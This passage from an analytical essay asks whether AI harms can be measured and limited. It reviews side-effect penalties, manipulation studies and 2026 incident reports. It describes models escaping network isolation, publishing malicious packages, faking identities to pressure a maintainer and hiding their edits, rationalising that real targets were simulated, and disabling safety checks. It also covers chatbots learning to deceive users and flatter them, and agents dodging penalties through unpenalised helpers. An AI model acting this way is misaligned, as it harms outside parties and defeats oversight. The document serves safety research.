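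A company could wait and label conversations by what happened to the users. If it followed 10,000 users for a year and 1 per cent became seriously isolated, it would have 100 bad outcomes. Each outcome would follow hundreds of conversations, and the company wouldn't know which ones had contributed. Some of these users would have become isolated anyway. The company would probably have replaced the chatbot before it had the results.

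Some harms happen immediately, but the judge cannot see them. A crowdworker may not know that a drug dose is ten times too high, or that a working program contains a security hole. Better judges can solve part of this problem, since a pharmacist can check the dose and a security engineer can test the program. It is harder to find a judge for a sales agent that leaves out a fact that would have changed a customer's mind. The judge would need to know the fact, notice that it was missing and understand why it mattered to that customer.

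## Attempts to measure power, side effects and manipulation

A judge who reads a single reply can miss harm that builds up slowly or that depends on a missing fact. A general measure of influence would avoid this problem, because it would show how much an agent was changing the world, or could change it, without anyone having to recognise each kind of harm. Designers could then limit influence as engineers limit torque. Researchers have proposed several such measures. Whether any could support a cost constraint depends mainly on two of the four conditions for a measurable hazard. There must be an agreed limit, and the agent must be unable to lower the reading without lowering the harm.

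### Options that an agent closes off

A robot that earns reward for carrying a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer could add a cost for broken vases, but would have to do the same for everything else in the room that the robot could damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a penalty for closing off options of any kind. Breaking the vase would incur this penalty because the robot could no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

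Their measure, relative reachability, compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z}\max\big(R(s';z)-R(s;z),\,0\big).$$

Here N is the number of possible states, and R(s; z) is how easily the agent can get from s to a state z. It is 1 if the agent is already in z, falls as the number of steps grows, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. Suppose a world has ten states, and the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing. After breaking a vase, it can reach only six. Ignoring the number of steps, the penalty is 4/10, or 0.4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

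Krakovna and colleagues subtract a weighted penalty from the reward instead of setting a limit, for a reason that is relevant to cost constraints in general. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which can't be undone, so a constraint that the starting state must stay reachable would forbid the omelette however much the agent's owner wanted it. A weighted penalty can let the agent break eggs for an omelette but still deter it from walking through a vase to save a few seconds. A limit above zero could also allow the omelette, but few people have an opinion about what share of all possible states an agent should be allowed to make unreachable.

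### Attainable utility preservation

An agent that gains control of a factory closes off few of its own options, so relative reachability barely registers the change. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a measure that comes closer to power. It penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue other goals, which the designer supplies as a set of extra reward functions. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward that the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then did its best for that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

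$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

Suppose two other goals have values of 5 and 3 if the agent does nothing, and 9 and 3 if it acts. The penalty is |9 − 5| + |3 − 3| = 4. It would also be 4 if the action lowered the first goal's value from 5 to 1. To make penalties comparable between situations, the researchers divide by the total value of doing nothing, here 8, which gives 0.5. They then multiply by a weight, usually 0.67, so the penalty lowers the agent's reward by about a third of a point. The agent will act only if it gains more than that from the task.

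A penalty on losses alone would not deter an agent from disabling its off-switch. The agent can achieve none of its goals once it is off, so if it expects someone to switch it off, disabling the switch improves its prospects of achieving nearly all of them. The penalty therefore covers gains too, even though a more capable agent could also do its proper task better.

The other goals need not be related to the harm. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, on the theory that wrecking expensive equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer left out. They normally used 30 random goals but found that five were enough.

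### What the gridworld tests found

Both teams tested their measures in gridworlds, simulated worlds of a few squares. Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five of them. In each, the agent could see the reward for its task but not a second score, which fell if the agent caused a particular side effect.

| Side effect | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
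| Wedging a crate in a corner | Caused it | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Bumping into a person | Caused it | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Disabling an off-switch | Caused it | Caused it | Avoided it |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Avoided it | Caused it | Avoided it |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoided it | Avoided it | Avoided it |

The agents with the perfect record could predict the results of their actions nine steps ahead. A version that compared only the next step disabled the off-switch, because its comparison did not extend far enough to include the shutdown.

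The vase result comes from the choice of baseline. In that test the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the rescued vase counts as a deviation because it would otherwise have broken. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing the world with its starting state causes a different problem. In a simulated sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with that baseline took a dish off the belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would have been an irreversible change.

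Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both worked best when they compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. With this baseline, both passed the vase, sushi and box tests of Krakovna and colleagues. But the exact version of relative reachability requires computing the distance between every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds.

### SafeLife

SafeLife is a much larger test. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) calls avoiding side effects "a large and unsolved problem". The test is built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Researchers separately measure how much it disturbs green patterns that the reward does not cover, which gives SafeLife the kind of second measurement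 that a test of a specification needs.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gave the agent a single extra goal. A neural network compressed each view of the world into one number, without anyone choosing what the number stood for, and the goal was to make that number large. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

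| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, with few green patterns nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, with many green patterns nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The number tracked damage to the green patterns to some degree in every task, which is surprising because no one chose what the goal would mean. With a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value, the agent did less damage in two of the tasks than it did with the trained number, but it also earned less reward, and usually none when cells appeared at random.

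The penalty had to be weighted carefully. Raising its final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights the agent stopped moving. Adding goals made the results worse, although it had improved them in the gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain why. Without an explanation, a designer can't predict when the measurement will stop tracking the damage. There is also no agreed limit on the measurement, because its units depend on what the network learned.

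### Doing nothing, doing good and delegating

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, show that inaction can be a dangerous baseline for comparison, since a driver who does nothing on a motorway will crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a related problem on winding roads. Letting go of the wheel would wreck the car at any moment, so an agent that spills coffee over the seats does no worse than the baseline and receives no penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defends baselines with bad outcomes on the grounds that they filter out harm the agent did not cause, but it leaves open how to choose one.

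The second difficulty is that useful work changes the world too. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction gives off ten kilograms of oxygen and another gives off one kilogram of poison, the agent will prefer the poison, which has less mass but does more harm. The same penalty would discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no expense. A designer can fix this by giving different values to different changes, but that means writing down what people care about, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

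They also point out that the weight on such a penalty is the Lagrange multiplier of an implied limit. Designers often start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful. The range of useful weights can be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage.

An agent could also avoid the penalty by building a second agent that has the same task but no penalty. The first agent could then do nothing, which has a penalty of zero by definition, while the second pursued the task without restraint. Building the second agent may incur a one-time penalty, but even that could be small if the first agent does not control the second, because the first agent's own ability to pursue other goals need not change much. The gridworld agents of Turner and colleagues could not do this because they could only move or stay put, but a software agent that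 can start other programs could.

### Labelling power and harm in text games

People can also label influence directly, at least in a fictional world where every possible action is known. In 2023 Pan and others published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes. In many of them the player picks from a list of actions, and each action carries labels for its consequences. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe the three groups of labels:

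- **Power** is the sum of an action's effects on physical energy, money, other people's well-being and social standing.
- **Ethical violations** come in 13 kinds, among them deception, manipulation, stealing and killing.
- **Disutility** records whether the action makes other characters worse off.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents on ten of the games. One agent learned only to score points, and another, following Pan's design, had an "artificial conscience". During this second agent's training, a language model estimated how harmful each action was. If the estimate passed a threshold, the agent's value for that action fell by a fixed amount. The researchers' own method did not change the first agent's training, but adjusted its choices during play using classifiers they had trained on the labels.

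The table shows points as a percentage of those available. The other columns are scaled so that a player who chooses at random scores 100. Each adjusted agent avoided one kind of harm. For these agents, the power and violation scores are averages, and the last column shows the score of the agent that avoided manipulation.

| Agent | Points | Power | All violations | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
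| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 | 167 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 105 |
| Adjusted, half weight | 15.6 | 96 | 100 | 84 |
| Adjusted, full weight | 11.9 | 88 | 95 | 76 |
| Adjusted with the true labels | 13.1 | 89 | 82 | 30 |

Training for points alone raised every kind of harm well above the random level. The artificial conscience then cut violations and power by about a third each and kept 93 per cent of the points. Adjusting the agent during play reduced particular harms further, but at half weight it lost nearly half the points. With this method, though, a designer can change the target without retraining.

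An agent with perfect labels for one harm still committed 82 per cent as many violations in total as a random player, partly because agents substituted one harm for another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games offer deception as the milder way past an obstacle. If a designer limited only killing, more lying would therefore offset some of the reduction, much as the agent with two tactics moved its effort from x to y.

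Labelling is unusually easy in the games because an agent can only choose from actions that a writer has already written, so it cannot invent a form of manipulation that nobody has labelled. The scores have no agreed limit, and 100 is just the score that random choices produce. Power is especially hard to limit, because a good hospital director has more money, energy and social standing than a burglar does. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method that lets the designer choose a target rate of avoidable violations. In one of the games, the method kept an agent close to that rate by using a penalty derived from attainable utility preservation.

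Outside fiction, somebody has to judge each action after it happens. *SysAdmin* (2026) measured how often current models seek power as a means to an end when they have access to a computer system. A judge model flagged 1.82 per cent of tasks. People who reviewed its 51 flags rejected 11, which would lower the rate to about 1.4 per cent. Such a test can show that power-seeking is rare in the situations it covers. It would be less reliable as a cost in training, because about a fifth of the flags were wrong and the agent could exploit cases the judge misses.

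### Manipulation learned from user feedback

A company might hope that its users will report manipulation by giving bad ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot trains on such ratings. They used language models to play the users, and trained a small chatbot that had already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up. There were four kinds of conversation:

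- **Therapy.** A user wants approval for something harmful, such as theft or drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage it.
- **Booking.** The software for buying a ticket returns an error that the user cannot see. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice.** A user is undecided about a harmful action. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree with the user, however extreme the opinion.

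These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, and similar ones appeared in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Not all real users are so easily led, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored the same as the original chatbot on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

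A limit on average cost would have the same problem. Suppose a perfect cost model scored each manipulative conversation 1 and every other conversation 0. If the chatbot manipulated every susceptible user and nobody else, its average cost would be 0.02, which complies with a limit of 0.05. To prevent this, the company would have to identify the susceptible users and apply the limit to them separately.

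Williams and colleagues then tried filtering the training data. Before each training round, GPT-4o-mini removed the conversations it classified as harmful. They tested the filter with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. A fourth version kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid, which makes it the closest of the four to a cost. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

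It failed in two ways. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge detected most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline replies that passed. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming false success, as intended, but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. These replies still left the user without a ticket, but gave the judge much less to flag.

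Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A company that relied on those scores would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic because its users enjoy the harmful action and rate the chatbot accordingly. The experiments therefore can't show how often a commercial chatbot would learn such habits. They do show that an agent can lower a judge's harm rating without reducing the harm, even when no one has instructed it to deceive.

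### Experiments with human participants

Researchers have also measured how manipulation affects real people. The largest of these efforts, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), comprises nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative cues and how much talking to the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, compared with reading fixed information cards.

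Either could in principle become a cost. A program could count cues immediately, but only those that somebody has listed. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) gives reason to doubt that a list would be enough. In a randomised trial, 233 people rated a set of options before and after talking to an AI agent. Agents with a hidden manipulative aim shifted the ratings towards harmful options, and also giving agents a set of established manipulation strategies did not increase the harm. The aim was enough without the set, though the agents that lacked it may have found the same tactics themselves.

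The change in people's beliefs is harder to disguise, but honest persuasion changes beliefs too, so a chatbot that convinces a smoker to quit would score highly for manipulation. Experimenters can avoid this problem by designing choices in which they know which option is harmful. To do the same, a company whose chatbot discusses mortgages, grief and holidays would have to know the right answer for each user.

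A company could instead ask people whether they feel manipulated. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) did so with 1,137 adults, who imagined using a companion app and read its reply to a goodbye. Some replies were neutral, and others used emotional pressure, fear of missing out or coercion. Participants rated how manipulative the reply seemed and how likely they were to leave the app. A limit on such ratings would have the same weakness as a limit on complaints.

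*AI Watchdog* (2026) was designed to measure whether people notice manipulation separately from whether they resist it. Participants could flag suspicious messages as they read, and the researchers recorded how often they chose the option the AI was steering them towards. These flags can't supply a limit for manipulation as button presses did for pain in the Mainz experiment, because people always feel the pain they are in, but manipulation may work best on those who don't notice it.

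Numerical scales for manipulation exist. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) sorted messages by intensity for an experiment with 120 participants and classed scores below 0.33 as low. That threshold separates the experimental conditions and is not tied to an amount of harm that people have agreed to accept. The participants were recruited through academic and professional networks, and all had used chatbots before.

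### Harm as a comparison

The lack of a general definition of harm underlies these difficulties. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a definition based on causal models, in which an action harms someone if it leads to a worse outcome than another action would have. They applied it to the choice of drug doses, using a model fitted to trial data, and found doses that were significantly less harmful than the usual method's and no less effective.

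Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to agents that make a series of decisions. In their example, four patients each need treatment twice. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and harms patients in only a quarter of the cases. Their method subtracts a weighted harm rate from the outcome, where the harm rate for an action a compared with a reference action a′ is

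$$\Pr\big(Y(a)<Y(a')\big).$$

Y(a) is the outcome a person would have after action a. A designer could just as well limit the rate at which people end up worse off. People could discuss a limit such as "at most 1 per cent of patients worse off than with standard care".

Each patient receives one treatment, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Suppose that in a perfect randomised trial 60 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 50 per cent without it. The trial would give the same results whether the drug cured an extra 10 per cent of all patients and harmed no one, or cured the 50 per cent who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevented the recovery of another 40 per cent who would have got better untreated.

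Li and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption about ρ, the correlation between a person's two possible outcomes. With bell-shaped outcomes, the harm rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a')-r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where r is an average outcome, σ is a standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a treatment is better than its alternative by 1 point on average, and both standard deviations are 2. If the two outcomes are unrelated, the treatment harms 36 per cent of people. If their correlation is 0.9, it harms 13 per cent. No amount of ordinary data can settle which is right, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. The records must also include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and its result.

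Philosophers and computer scientists dispute how to define harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) distinguishes definitions based on whether an action caused a harm from definitions based on whether the person would otherwise have been better off. The two can give different results when a sales agent talks a customer into a worthless insurance policy. If a rival's agent would have sold the customer the same policy an hour later, the first agent caused the loss, but the customer would have been no better off without that agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formalizes both definitions for an AI's decisions and measures harm relative to a baseline decision.

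The choice of baseline matters again here, and it depends on what customers are owed. An agent that sells an overpriced but useful policy may have helped the customer compared with no conversation, but it has done harm compared with an honest adviser. A company that chose the honest adviser as its baseline could randomly assign customers to the agent or to such an adviser and compare their average losses, which requires no assumption about ρ. It would still have to wait for the losses to appear, and an average could hide the ruin of a few customers.

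## What incidents with software agents and chatbots show

A company may need months to learn whether a sales agent has cost its customers money, but it can find out within seconds how much of its own money an agent has spent. Computers keep exact records of payments, network connections, deleted files and the permissions a program uses. These records are the software counterpart of a torque sensor's readings, with the advantage that the system keeping them can also block the action, as when an operating system prevents a file from being deleted.

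Limits of this kind usually apply while the agent is working, like the building's own checks at the chiller plants. A designer could also use the same records as costs in training. Either way, the limit covers only what the records cover, and several incidents in 2026 involved harm that the records did not cover.

### Limits on money, permissions and connections

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to register an email address. The model needed a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, but failed. It then found a free way to register and carried on. Its lack of money had the same effect as a spending cap of zero, preventing the purchase but not the harm the model went on to do, which required no money.

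A limit on permissions had a similarly partial effect at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI described using new monitoring while replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. In one case, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging into other machines without a good reason. It got into machines that belonged to the employee it was working for but not into those of other employees, presumably because it had only that employee's permissions.

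In another case, the model started a second copy of a coding tool with its safety checks switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. A log can record both actions exactly, but recognising them as misbehaviour requires knowing that the task didn't call for them. The new monitoring caught considerably more misbehaviour than before but missed these two cases, which OpenAI considered minor.

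OpenAI also restricts network connections. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours later. Most of the delay came after the system had correctly detected the problem.

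### An internet connection left open by mistake

The test in which Mythos 5 registered the email address was one of four incidents that Anthropic reported. In each, the company had given a model a "capture-the-flag" exercise, which involves finding hidden data on a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and in seven runs the models got into real systems.

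| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Kept calling the internet a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into other organisations' accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
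| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

The boundary that the models crossed is easy to measure, because a connection to the public internet either exists or doesn't. The intended limit was zero connections, and network equipment can block a connection before any data passes. But the limit was stated only in the instructions, and no equipment enforced it. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned.

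Nobody read the records in time either. Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access. In August, it found the remaining incident in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, seven months after the incident happened.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A cost of 1 for every transcript with such signs would therefore have penalised more than a million other transcripts for each of the seven runs. This makes the number of connections almost useless as a measure of harm for an agent that needs the internet to do its job. It doesn't matter for an agent that should never go online,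 since a designer can block all access.

### Deciding whether a model was reckless

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation. By September, it had changed its view and found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, meaning that a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm. The record of what the models had done had not changed, and the new conclusion came from experiments in which researchers took apart the transcripts and reran them.

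When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had followed only about 1 per cent of its actions with a clear statement that the evidence came from real systems. As in the Cruise collision, the system had received the evidence and misread it.

The researchers also restarted the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still took the next step towards its target in about 45 per cent of reruns, much the same as without the added signs. Only telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route,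 and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of reruns.

Reminding the model which systems the exercise covered worked well only briefly. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent after one more turn of its own work, and in 40 per cent after three turns. A spending cap doesn't weaken this way, because a bank can enforce it just as reliably on later payments.

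None of these numbers measures recklessness directly. People had to decide which experiments would reveal it and how much evidence a careful agent would need before stopping. Anthropic calls its ratings subjective. It rated Opus 4.7 as less worrying than Mythos 5 in some respects, partly because Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic could not check all their grades by hand, so it has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

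It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 was also dishonest. When it admitted a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. It was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm in what it took to be a private note as in an ordinary answer. Some of these answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports. But Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and no attempt to hide its actions.

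An automated judge could in principle assign a cost to recklessness. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have caught the other incidents Anthropic tested, but they missed the one with Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A model trained against such a judge could lower its cost by producing more persuasive excuses. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

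### An attack over a permitted connection

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

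In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had allowed the internet access that the agent used for the attack. But the agent's assignment was to attack a simulated network, not real people. A record of connections can't show that the agent went beyond this assignment, because an agent can connect to the same website either to download a tool or to deceive the tool's author.

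AISI's security team discovered the behaviour indirectly, from a network reading that showed data leaving through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some network restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, it might have continued for longer.

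AISI could have prevented these fake identities by forbidding agents to open accounts, since new accounts are easy to count and block. But an agent with one legitimate account can still lie to a maintainer, and detecting the lie requires comparing what the agent wrote with what it had reason to believe. AISI could not say at first when the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people.

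AISI (2026) returned to this question in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the accompanying report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), describes the experiments in full. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

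With about four additions, Mythos 5's answers more often than not described an attack as harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where their own answers described an attack as harmful to real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test, which may explain part of the improvement.

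The researchers identified 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding tools, although human programmers use these tools too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had merely been careless, some of their errors should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

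People had to recognise these arguments as invalid before a program could count them. The count could now serve as a cost, but, like a count of manipulative cues, it would cover only what is on its list. A model trained against it might learn to use other bad arguments, or to attack without giving any reason. The models reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model, and the remaining runs contained no such reasoning to judge.

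### Offline training and a 35-second halt

During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had set up the barrier it intended. But the agents were allowed to use an internal service that supplied software components, and they reached the internet through it, 日本時事新聞 reports. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart also left messages for each other there.

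In November, OpenAI set out its response in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, behind three layers of containment. Teams of its strongest models continually test these layers by trying to break out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically stops the job.

A central system called Control Room can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. The delay occurs because the infrastructure stores each permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

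In September, an agent could have kept working for two and a half hours after a person began investigating, so 35 seconds is a large improvement. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or program gives the order. If detection took 15 minutes again, the agent would have 15 minutes and 35 seconds. In a case like that of Mythos 5 at AISI, where internet access was allowed, the order could not be given until someone recognised that the agent was doing something wrong.

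OpenAI relies on containment during research because, in its view, training alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once employees start using a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring. A model in training can do without the network, so a limit of zero connections suits it, but an assistant that can't read messages or fetch a document is of little use to staff.

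### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gave its account of the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's own tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its required pre-release tests tracked it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

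OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Over the weekend, user feedback and its own observations showed that something was wrong, and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version. No system was measuring the quantity that had changed, so no alarm had gone off.

OpenAI initially attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal from which the simulated therapy chatbot learned to manipulate susceptible users.

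A cost constraint is designed to avoid this weakness of weighted sums, where adding a new reward reduces the relative weight of every older term. With a limit on sycophancy, the Lagrange multiplier would have risen until the model was back within the limit, whatever the new reward encouraged. But the multiplier rises only in response to a measured cost, and OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy in place.

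Afterwards, the company began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user tests looked good. In August 2025, its announcement *Introducing GPT-5* reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent.

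Developers can now count instances of one form of the harm and could set a limit on them. But no one has established that 6 per cent is acceptable, whereas the Mainz experiment tied a pressure to the onset of pain. The tests also cover only known kinds of flattery, and a model that flattered only a small, vulnerable group could do well on them.

### What incident reports leave out

The organisations involved chose which of these events to disclose. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and an internal safety group settles disagreements, 日本時事新聞 reports. Anthropic and AISI published unflattering details and arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to do its own reviews. Other developers may have had similar incidents and said nothing, so the number of published cases depends on developers' openness as well as on how models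 behave.

Incidents also have no control group. Anthropic cautioned in its first report that its three cases were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*). It still noted, as an encouraging sign, that only the most recent model had recognised a real target and stopped unprompted. When Anthropic later reran that model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

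Even the counts from AISI's test are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. But the nine runs were not independent, because one agent had left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty task description had also led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. These rates can't be applied to ordinary users, who get models with filters and rarely request cyberattacks.

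Simulated replications give researchers the control group that incidents lack, but they are less realistic. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, because models have made the same statement about real environments.

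Harms that nobody notices don't get reported, so a shortage of reports about manipulation is not evidence that it is rarer than break-ins. Anthropic could find a break-in from January by searching old transcripts for web addresses, because a connection leaves the same kind of trace whether or not anyone is looking for it. A company has no comparable search term for counting last year's manipulative conversations. The sycophancy of April 2025 was noticed within days because it was crude and affected a great many people at once. A slower change, or one confined to a few lonely users, might never have been reported as an incident.
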